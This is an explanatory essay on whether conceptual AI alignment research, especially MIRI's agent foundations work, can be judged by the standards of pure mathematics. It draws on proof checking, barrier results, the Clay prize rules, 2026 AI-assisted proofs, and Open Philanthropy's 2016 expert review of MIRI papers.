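# Whether conceptual alignment research can be judged as pure mathematics is

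## How mathematicians judge results, and what conceptual alignment research is

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Much of it is experimental: researchers train a model, alter something and measure how its behaviour changes. Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof. Its best-known branch, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical theory of how idealised agents reason, decide, trust their successors and hold goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started agent foundations as a research programme and set out its problems between 2014 and 2018.

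Researchers in empirical fields can settle disputes with experiments. Conceptual alignment researchers and pure mathematicians mostly work without them, yet mathematicians still agree to an unusual degree about which results are right. Whether alignment researchers can judge their work in the same way depends on what produces that agreement and whether the same conditions hold in alignment theory.

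### Proofs, problems and barriers

A proof is a chain of statements, each of which follows by accepted rules of logic from axioms, definitions or earlier statements. A reader can in principle check every step without trusting the writer. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) treats this as what sets mathematics apart, because anyone can check a proof without the prover's permission, whereas an outsider can test a company's claims about its AI system only if the company gives them access.

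Published proofs leave out steps that a specialist can supply. Journal editors therefore send papers to referees, who look for errors and gaps and advise on whether the result deserves publication. Other mathematicians may later find errors the referees missed when they teach the theorem, generalise it or build on it.

Mathematicians often know in advance what they are looking for, which helps them judge results. A target problem is a question stated precisely enough that people who disagree about much else would agree whether a proposed answer solves it. When nobody has stated such a question, researchers may instead work from desiderata, a list of properties a solution should have. Two people can accept the same desiderata and still disagree about whether a proposal satisfies them well enough, or whether the list was the right one.

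Negative results also guide research. An impossibility result is a proof that no object meets a given set of conditions. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, for example, that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. A barrier result is a proof that a whole class of methods cannot settle a given question.

The standard example of a barrier comes from the P versus NP problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay (1975) imagined giving every computer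 an oracle, a device that determines in a single step whether any given item belongs to some fixed set. Many of the proof methods then in use relativise, meaning that they work unchanged when computers have an oracle, whatever the set.

Baker, Gill and Solovay then constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. To make them equal, they could use an oracle so powerful that it removes the difference between finding and checking. To make them different, they built a set B in stages and asked, for each length n, whether B contains any string of that length. Checking a proposed string takes one query, but a machine that has to find the answer by itself can query only a small fraction of the 2ⁿ strings once n is large. At each stage they could therefore see what a given machine answered, then choose which of the unqueried strings to put in B so that the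 answer was wrong. A method that relativises would have to give the same answer with both oracles, so no such method can settle P versus NP.

This gave researchers a quick test for claimed solutions. If an argument would still work with an arbitrary oracle, a reader can know that it contains an error before finding the error. Researchers also knew to look for methods that do not relativise. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, used algebraic methods of this kind to prove a major theorem about interactive proofs. P versus NP remained open, but researchers knew more about why.

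### The Clay rules and the Navier-Stokes claim

Mathematicians rarely write down their criteria for accepting a result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which funds mathematical research, had to do so after it offered $1 million in 2000 for a solution to each of seven open problems. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022, text dated September 2018), a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass while other mathematicians examine it. The solution must also win general acceptance in the global mathematics community and answer the questions in the problem's official description.

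Clay takes no submissions from authors, since a plausible solution to such a famous problem would be nearly impossible to miss. As evidence that a solution has been accepted, it may consider publications about it by independent researchers, discussions of it at conferences and awards it has won. Clay decides only afterwards whether to convene a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution in detail. If Clay cannot decide whether the solution is correct, it may award nothing.

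Clay judges a paper against the exact wording of the official problem description and disregards one that addresses only a closely related scientific question. For P versus NP and the Navier-Stokes problem, a proof in either direction counts. For the other problems, if a counterexample shows only that the question needs rewording, Clay may pay a small sum from other funds and leave the million-dollar prize open.

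An AI system tested these rules in 2026. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether an incompressible fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, or blowup, in which its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that blowup can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to the company's account in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the agents took 88 hours to reach the proof and another 17 to translate it into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer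 can check step by step.

Charles Fefferman's official description offers four statements to prove, A to D. In A and B, smooth flows last forever. In C and D, they can break down, and an outside force is allowed to push the fluid. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. Specialists also wanted to know what happens without a force, which the result left open, as Hindustan Times noted in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. This does not matter for the prize, because Fefferman's description had already allowed a force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a paper claiming breakdown without a force, but they did not include a file of numerical data that readers need to check a key step.

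OpenAI's claim does not yet meet Clay's conditions. OpenAI released the manuscript itself and has said it does not intend to claim the prize. Even if a qualifying journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the two-year wait would run until September 2028. On 11 September, the institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its own process "deliberately unhurried".

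General acceptance is harder to judge. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the Lean code compiled and the community seemed to agree the result was correct, but that the 166-page manuscript was not written for humans and did not yet teach them much. *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* (UA.News) relayed a later BBC News report that people had not yet verified the proof as confidently as another AI-assisted result, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is also a Clay problem.

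The two cases differ partly because of a job that Lean leaves to people. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times put it in *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. For the Riemann hypothesis, two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared library examined the statement and the proof, some 17 million lines of code, and certified them on 21 November, a day after Alpöge released them. Clay has still not decided what to do about the prize for that problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

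De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain the unease by distinguishing two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a deduction that a mechanical procedure can check, while a proof in the intelligible sense gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to get both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated deduction without first understanding why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier-Stokes question but not yet a solution. Their use of the word "solution" is debatable, but the signs of acceptance that Clay looks for, such as articles and conferences by independent researchers, do come from people who have understood the ideas.

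### When experts disagree about a proof

Even without machines, expert checking is less uniform than its reputation suggests. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Matthew Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and Lara Alcock (2013) showed 109 research-active mathematicians a short undergraduate calculus argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant, and asked whether it was a valid proof. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ fails at k = −1 because it divides by k + 1. The argument chose the constant of integration so that the rule gave (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), then let k approach −1, where this expression tends to ln x. This assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is true here but needs a justification that the argument did not give.

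About 27 per cent of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most kept their verdict.

Since the theorem is not in doubt, the disagreement was about how much a proof may leave out. A single argument, perhaps a borderline one, also cannot show how often mathematicians disagree in this way. In *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof*, Weber and Jennifer Czocher (2019) asked more than ninety mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed about the ones that used ordinary methods but were divided over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. They seem to share a real standard for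 ordinary proofs, though it is looser for unusual ones.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was one of those edge cases. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent, which is the density of a grocer's pile of oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined some 250 pages of mathematics with large computer calculations that ruled out the possible counterexamples. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After several years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all of the computer work. The journal published a version in 2005. By then Hales had begun the Flyspeck project to write out the whole proof in a form a computer could check, and he and his collaborators finished it in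 2014. De Toffoli and Duede cite the case as one where formal checking established that an intelligible but hard-to-check argument was a proof.

Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has had no such ending. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor and a + b = c. If r is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c, the conjecture states that for any exponent larger than 1, c exceeds r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. In 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers totaling about 500 pages, written in terms of his own theory, which few others could follow. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto in March 2018 and left convinced that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that no small change would repair. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory in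 ways that destroyed its meaning.

The papers nevertheless appeared in 2021 in a refereed journal that Mochizuki's own institute publishes. Mochizuki was the journal's editor-in-chief, though he took no part in handling the papers. A small group of mathematicians accepts the proof, but most number theorists still treat abc as open. In 2024 Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona proposed a repaired version of the argument, which both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected. In 2025 Mochizuki endorsed translating his theory into Lean.

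The abc conjecture has no Clay prize, but the dispute over Mochizuki's proof shows why Clay requires general acceptance as well as publication. Mochizuki had a target that everyone agreed on, a journal with referees and years of scrutiny, but he lacked a body of independent experts who could restate his argument in their own terms and confirm that it held. A new theory with its own vocabulary is hard to check this way even in number theory, which has many specialists, and alignment theory has far fewer.

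### How mathematicians judge importance

A referee may recommend rejecting a correct paper because its theorem is trivial or uninteresting. Mathematicians have no procedure for judging importance comparable to checking a proof. In *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007), the mathematician Terence Tao listed some twenty things the phrase might mean, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, finding a unifying theory, and elegance. He declined to rank them. His main example was Szemerédi's theorem of 1975, which guarantees that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length. The statement alone looks like a curiosity, but its successive proofs drew on combinatorics, dynamical systems and Fourier analysis, and each led to work elsewhere, including the proof by Ben Green and Tao that the primes contain such sequences. Tao thought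 good work tends to be recognizable by the further good work it leads to, which often takes decades to see.

Tao (2026) applied a similar test to Navier-Stokes in a Mastodon post shortly before OpenAI's announcement. He wrote that an answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate, since engineers already know well what computer simulations of fluids can and cannot do. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose. He compared such problems to lighthouses that attract human effort in an interview with the *New York Times* (Metz, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*).

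Collas thinks importance comes from an earlier step, the choice of definitions. In his words, "a theorem is only as good as the notions it is stated in." A proof checker takes the definitions as given, so people have to decide whether they capture the intended meaning.

In alignment theory, a verdict on correctness is a judgement of whether a proof is valid, and a verdict on relevance is a judgement of whether a correct result bears on the safety of real AI systems. Relevance is a stricter standard than importance in pure mathematics, where a theorem can be important because it leads to other theorems. A theorem about agents with unlimited computing power might lead to many more theorems about such agents without helping anyone build or test a real system. Alignment researchers also want results in time to use them, whereas pure mathematicians can wait decades to see what a result leads to.

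### Agent foundations and its problems

Alex Altair is an independent researcher who began working on agent foundations in 2022. His *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023) describes the field as a search for a mathematical formulation of what it means for something to be an agent, so that people can work out how agents may act and how to build them safely. Some researchers ask what an ideal agent should do. Others try to say which systems count as agents at all, or look for designs that are safe or limited in principle. Altair wants to use proofs to understand how systems behave, rather than to build an AI that is proven safe. He puts theory first because people may get only one chance to build a very powerful system safely, which would rule out the trial and error that other sciences rely on.

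MIRI's staff did most of the early work. Others now work alone, as Altair has, or in small groups. John Wentworth, for example, studies whether different minds will arrive at the same abstract concepts, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, states alignment questions in terms close to those of complexity theory.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's first technical agenda in 2014 and published a later version as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They began with how to design a highly reliable agent, and split this into four problems:

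- **Realistic world-models.** Standard theory places an agent outside its environment, like a player at a game board. A real system is part of the world it reasons about, and it is smaller than that world. Soares and Fallenstein asked how such an agent should learn, and what it would mean for it to do well.
- **Decision theory.** An agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each action. If it is a deterministic program, it takes only one of them, and it needs some principled way to reason about the others. The difficulty grows when other agents can predict its choice by reading its source code.
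- **Logical uncertainty.** This is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what one already knows but is too costly to compute, such as a distant digit of π.
- **Vingean reflection.** The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge. The problem is how an agent can trust a successor, or a later version of itself, whose reasoning it cannot predict in detail.

They added two more areas, error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance was mainly about how to design an agent that lets its operators correct it or switch it off when they have made a mistake in building it. Value specification was about how an agent could learn what people want from examples that never cover every case. A second MIRI agenda, which Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch wrote in 2016, took up problems closer to machine learning. In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant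 regrouped the older problems under the heading "embedded agency", which refers to agents that are part of their world. Later that year MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and outsiders cannot check unpublished proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein defended this order of work by analogy with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. Practical programs took decades longer, but their designers knew what they were approximating. MIRI's researchers thought that nobody could yet describe an aligned agent, even assuming unlimited computing power, and that faster computers would not supply the missing understanding. The analogy makes the programme look better than it should in one respect, because the rules of chess define winning and Shannon therefore had a target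 problem before he began.

Most of the agenda's items are not target problems in that sense. Soares and Fallenstein could say what was wrong with existing theories and what they wanted from a better one, but someone who proposed a theory of realistic world-models would also have to argue that it was the right theory. Altair's list has the same form. He asks what people mean when they say that a system optimises, whether one can measure how much optimisation is happening inside it, and how to tell whether a trained model contains an agent. He agrees that the field is, as it is commonly described, "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet share basic concepts and methods. He tests candidate definitions against examples such as a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap keeping water in, biological evolution, and human beings. He makes all of his research choices with the aim of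 "deconfusing" himself, so a formal certificate without insight, of the kind mathematicians complained about in September 2026, would be of little use to him.

Questions about definitions can still be settled, and Altair points to computability as an example. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and other logicians tried to define exactly what it means to follow a mechanical procedure. Their definitions looked quite different but turned out to pick out the same functions. Nobody can prove that these definitions capture the informal idea, because that idea is not a mathematical object, yet almost everyone agrees that they do. This is the best precedent that agent foundations has, and it sets a high bar, because the definitions converged without coordination and mathematicians already applied the informal notion confidently to particular cases.

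"Agent" and "intelligence" have no such record. Nguyen observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that early AI researchers had no shared conception of intelligence, so they often judged progress only within their own research programmes. A commenter on Altair's agenda had the same worry about agent foundations, asking "how would we know if we were making real progress?" Another reply defended a long period without clear feedback by pointing to Einstein, who noticed something odd about light at sixteen and needed about ten years to turn it into a theory, guided largely by his own taste. But physicists could compare the finished theory with measurements. Altair hopes that his theorems will apply to the real world, "even if through a long chain of approximations", but a correct theorem can lose its relevance at each approximation.

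### Four questions for each case

The comparison with mathematics comes down to four questions, which one can put to any result or open problem in alignment theory.

1. Do people check the proofs to a common standard? Journal referees, public scrutiny and formal verification in Lean would all count.
2. Do the researchers agree on the target? They may have a target problem like Fefferman's statements, or only desiderata whose wording and weight remain open to argument.
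3. Do barrier results guide the work? An impossibility result may rule out one design. A barrier result, like the one for P versus NP, tells researchers which methods to stop trying and helps them spot a failed attempt.
4. Can experts reach a verdict? They may agree that a proof is valid and still disagree about whether it matters for the safety of real AI systems, so the question needs one answer for correctness and another for relevance.

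## The 2016 expert review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, organised its own expert review of MIRI's research on agent foundations, much as a journal editor would for a mathematics paper. It was deciding how much money to give MIRI, and its staff still found the research hard to assess after years of talking with MIRI. Few people clearly had the background to judge the research, because MIRI worked outside academia, often on problems that fitted no established subfield. Open Philanthropy then published many of the reviews and its reasons for the grant.

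### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, and how it can reason about proofs in its own logic.
- *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Nate Soares, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and respects the logical relations between them.
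- Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study how to predict the results of computations that are too expensive to run by observing smaller ones.
- *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
- Logical induction was a new result that MIRI had not yet written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential.

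The theorem-prover paper belonged to the agenda's work on Vingean reflection, and the other four results to logical uncertainty.

Open Philanthropy constrained MIRI's choice of papers. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for new hires and it wanted to know what they might contribute. Some older papers might also have involved Paul Christiano, who was by then advising Open Philanthropy. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the online-learning paper as a single result. He had also proposed a game theory paper that he thought would impress reviewers most, but Open Philanthropy left it out.

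Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. All four worked on machine learning or AI safety. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Two advisers and two external reviewers read each of the four written papers, except the theorem-prover paper, which had only one external reviewer because so few people knew the area. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, heard a presentation of logical induction and wrote reviews of it.

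Open Philanthropy asked mainly the external reviewers to judge whether the papers were correct, and asked the advisers, who had thought about AI safety, to judge whether they were relevant. The external reviewers assessed whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were and how hard they would be to get. The form's suggested answers on difficulty ranged from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for one of the few people in the field who could do it. Leaving AI risk aside, the reviewers also assessed whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. The advisers assessed how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda, and whether more papers like it would reduce the risk from AI.

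Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. After the reviews came in, he spent a day discussing them with the advisers and two colleagues, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky.

### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five by external reviewers and four by advisers. Only three of the four advisers allowed their reviews to be published, so two of the papers have just one adviser review each.

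| Paper | Correctness | Difficulty | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover (one external reviewer, two advisers) | The external reviewer found no error and thought the logical foundations standard. | About 20 people in the world could have started the project at once. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year. | The external reviewer called it an important milestone. One adviser rated it about as promising as other AI safety research, the other as less promising than usual. |
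| *Inductive Coherence* (two external reviewers, one adviser) | One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct. The other found the approach logically defensible. | Neither external reviewer gave an estimate. One called the properties proved "fairly straightforward". | Neither external reviewer thought it helped much with reasoning on a limited computing budget. The adviser put it slightly below average for AI safety. |
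| Online learning (two external reviewers, one adviser) | One external reviewer found gaps in the main proof. The other doubted that every argument was rigorous. The adviser found the technical quality reasonable. | One external reviewer allowed a competent graduate student "a day or two". The other allowed an expert a couple of weeks, and a month or two for a correct write-up. | One external reviewer called it vaguely relevant to reasoning under computational limits and the other saw no significant contribution. The adviser put it at or below average for AI safety. |

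The theorem-prover paper did best. Its external reviewer gave the figure of 20 people because the project needed both metamathematics, the study of formal proof systems, and serious programming skill, and few people have both. The figure therefore reflects the rarity of the skills as much as the difficulty of the problem. The reviewer thought that universities could have trained a few such people every year, but that students mostly chose more fashionable subjects. The reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual program that updates itself.

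Both advisers respected the paper, and one thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew. But they doubted that it mattered for safety, because they expected advanced AI systems to rely on heuristics or training rather than mainly on proving theorems. Readers who agreed about a paper's contents could therefore rate it highly for correctness and difficulty but poorly for relevance.

The criticism of *Inductive Coherence* was about its definitions. Its algorithm takes a statement and a number n and returns an estimate of the statement's probability, which converges as n grows. The paper also requires the estimates to behave well along sequences of statements in which each implies the next. One external reviewer saw no reason for a decision-maker to care about such sequences. The algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially in n, and anyone who stops early cannot tell how far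 the estimate is from its limit. The reviewer suspected that no program could compute this distance in general. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, even the limit may not be a useful probability.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He argued that even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress, because existing theories of ideal prediction could not be computed at all and did not cover mathematical conjectures. He and the reviewer hardly disagreed about the mathematics. The reviewer wanted something that would help a reasoner with limited time, while MIRI wanted a computable ideal, and the paper under review did not state a target problem that would have shown either of them to be wrong.

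### The gaps in Lemma 7

The online-learning paper raised a more familiar kind of problem. Its forecaster has a collection of "experts", which are rules for making predictions, and learns the true outcomes after delays that can grow without limit. In ordinary online learning, a forecaster succeeds if its average regret (its extra loss compared with the best expert) goes to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this is not always possible with unbounded delays. They then give an algorithm, EvOp, with a weaker guarantee. If one of the experts is Bayes-optimal, meaning its predictions minimise expected loss given the observations so far, EvOp's predictions eventually match that expert's.

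EvOp compares experts on a sparse sequence of test predictions, chosen so that the tests are independent in a technical sense. The difference between two experts' total losses on these tests behaves like a random walk with drift, and the drift depends on whether one of them is Bayes-optimal. One of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers found three faults in Lemma 7, a main step in turning this idea into a proof.

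1. **Information from the future.** The proof needs a certain quantity to average zero at each test, given a record Gᵢ of what the forecaster has observed. But the definition of Gᵢ also involved the total number of tests, which depends on later outcomes. Someone who knew Gᵢ might therefore know something about the future, and the average might no longer be zero. In the same way, a fair coin need not look fair to someone who knows that the game will continue after this toss, if the rule for stopping depends on the toss.
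2. **A random threshold.** The proof used an inequality that limits the probability of a sum reaching a fixed threshold M, but applied it to a quantity that was itself random. The reviewer showed why this fails. If M is the sum itself, the sum reaches M with probability 1, while the inequality would give a probability below 1. The reviewer suggested proving the bound separately for each fixed value.
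3. **An unproved assertion.** The paper stated without proof that the variables in the argument form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each term depends on the past only through the term just before it. The reviewer thought that standard methods might avoid the need for this.

The next lemma had similar faults. The reviewer concluded that the proof as written did not establish the main theorem, but suspected that considerable effort would repair it. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, wrote clarifications to show that the variables depended only on earlier observations and did form a Markov chain. MIRI added these clarifications to the paper. Soares did not mention the random threshold in his reply.

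Up to this point the process worked as it does in mathematics. A stranger found specific faults, and the authors accepted the criticism and amended the proof. A journal would normally have sent the amended version back to the referee, but Open Philanthropy published no second review. The three people whose reviews of the paper it published also applied different standards, as the mathematicians in Inglis's experiment did when they judged the calculus argument. The adviser who found the technical quality reasonable mentioned none of the faults the stranger had found.

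The same external reviewer asked why the paper had not used the exponentially weighted average forecaster, a standard method that gives more weight to experts with lower losses so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single coin toss determines every outcome in a long run, and the outcomes are revealed only at the end of the run. By the end of a run of heads, the standard method favors the expert that always predicts heads, although the next toss is equally likely to come up tails. Anyone can settle this disagreement by working through the example, unlike the dispute over whether *Inductive Coherence* had the right definitions.

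### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the theorem-prover paper. Opinions of Kosoy's draft varied widely. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared everything under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more in that time.

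The comparison was unflattering, because several people had produced these results at an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015. But it did not cover all of MIRI's work, and student-years are a better measure of how hard theorems are to prove than of how well someone chose them. The reviewers also considered that choice, as the objections to *Inductive Coherence* show, but nobody had a comparable unit for measuring it.

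The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to reducing the risks from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people used deep learning to build transformative AI within twenty years. Some advisers thought that a version of the research could be valuable if MIRI pursued it effectively. Open Philanthropy called its own conclusion about the work's relevance particularly tentative.

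Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, and said that one could argue for any annual figure between zero and $1.5 million. Much of its case for giving anything did not depend on the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, helped bring other people into the field, and spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own judgement, since so few people were qualified to advise it. It expected to need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research within two or three years to keep renewing its support.

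### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares what he expected them to contain. Soares estimated the probabilities that the external reviewers would think each paper was good, "meh" or bad, but warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. The last column of the table is a rough interpretation of the actual reviews.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Outcome |
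|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | Good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Meh, or slightly worse |
| Online learning | 8% | 57% | 35% | Bad |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said they were mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions. The probabilities only weakly support this. If the first three outcomes count as good, meh and bad, Soares had given them probabilities of 10, 60 and 35 per cent, which multiply to about 2 per cent. Giving each label a one-in-three chance would have produced nearly 4 per cent. Three papers are far too few to rate a forecaster, but these results do not show unusual foresight.

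His written comments were more accurate. He expected readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it was hard and what it was for. He also expected reviewers to complain that the online-learning paper ignored standard simplifications in its field, and they did. He was wrong about the proofs, since he had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

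Soares also made separate forecasts for the advisers. He gave the theorem-prover paper a 50 per cent chance of a good verdict on progress by MIRI's own standards, but only a 15 per cent chance on importance for AI risk. For *Inductive Coherence* the figures were 45 and 20 per cent. He therefore expected relevance to be harder to establish than progress, even with readers who understood what MIRI was trying to do.

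### Could the reviewers see the point?

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a funder can learn almost nothing about its progress from the negative reviews.

A bad review is evidence against a research programme only to the extent that poor work is more likely than good work to receive one. Suppose that poor work has a 90 per cent chance of a bad review. If good work in an unfamiliar field has an 85 per cent chance, a bad review multiplies the odds that the work is poor by only 1.06. If good work has a 45 per cent chance, it multiplies them by 2. MIRI predicted that the reviews would be negative, but this does not show which case applies, because a sceptic would have predicted the same thing. It shows only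 that MIRI did not invent its explanation after seeing the reviews.

Some of the reviews support MIRI's explanation. The adviser whose review of *Inductive Coherence* was published thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result. The adviser on the online-learning paper added a note after talking to other reviewers and learning of a connection between logical uncertainty and a recognised problem in machine learning, where systems encounter data unlike their training data. The adviser still rated the paper poorly. Christiano had thought about these subjects the longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the four, though people who expect a subject to be fruitful are also more likely to spend years on it.

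The review's design also made it hard for reviewers who received one paper each to value part of what MIRI considered its achievement. Soares agreed that neither logical-uncertainty paper was compelling by itself. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1. The online-learning algorithm learns from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π it should treat a distant digit as equally likely to be 3 or 5. MIRI discovered that the simplest ways to do these two things were incompatible, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

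Even so, the point was visible to some readers. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* had read MIRI's blog post about the two papers, and said that the conflict between them was perhaps more interesting than the theorem and that he or she could imagine it leading somewhere. The theorem-prover paper hardly mentioned AI, and Soares had expected most reviewers not to understand the work, but its external reviewer understood and praised it. Soares also wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all of" the second external review of the online-learning paper, the harshest of the nine.

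MIRI's explanation is hardest to apply to Dewey, who remained unconvinced although he had worked with MIRI before, had a background in alignment research and spent about 100 hours on the agenda. Soares later took much of the blame. Dewey had asked which specific AI failure each line of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer even though MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found many misunderstandings. One critic of MIRI replied that if even Dewey could not follow the case, MIRI looked more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic thought it more likely that the research was unpromising or not very good.

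Before the review, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had given another reason why experts might undervalue its work. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, so reviewers who had not struggled with the problem would think they could have found those ideas themselves. Some good ideas do get this response, but so do trivial ones, so a reviewer's indifference is not enough to distinguish them. They can be distinguished by whether they lead to further good work, which is the sign of quality Tao relies on in mathematics. MIRI made this kind of argument when it said that the two criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, but the reviewers had no finished paper on logical induction to examine.

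More context would also not have removed the main disagreement about relevance, which Soares traced to two beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it was much harder to align a very capable AI system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI people built first. A reader could understand every proof in the five results and still disagree with him about both.

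### The second look in 2017

In mid-2017 Dewey published an essay on the part of agent foundations that MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which included all the work under review. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that this research would significantly help people build aligned AI if it matured and they did little other alignment research. He lowered the figure to about 10 per cent when he allowed for other alignment research, and thought this was the right figure to use for grant decisions.

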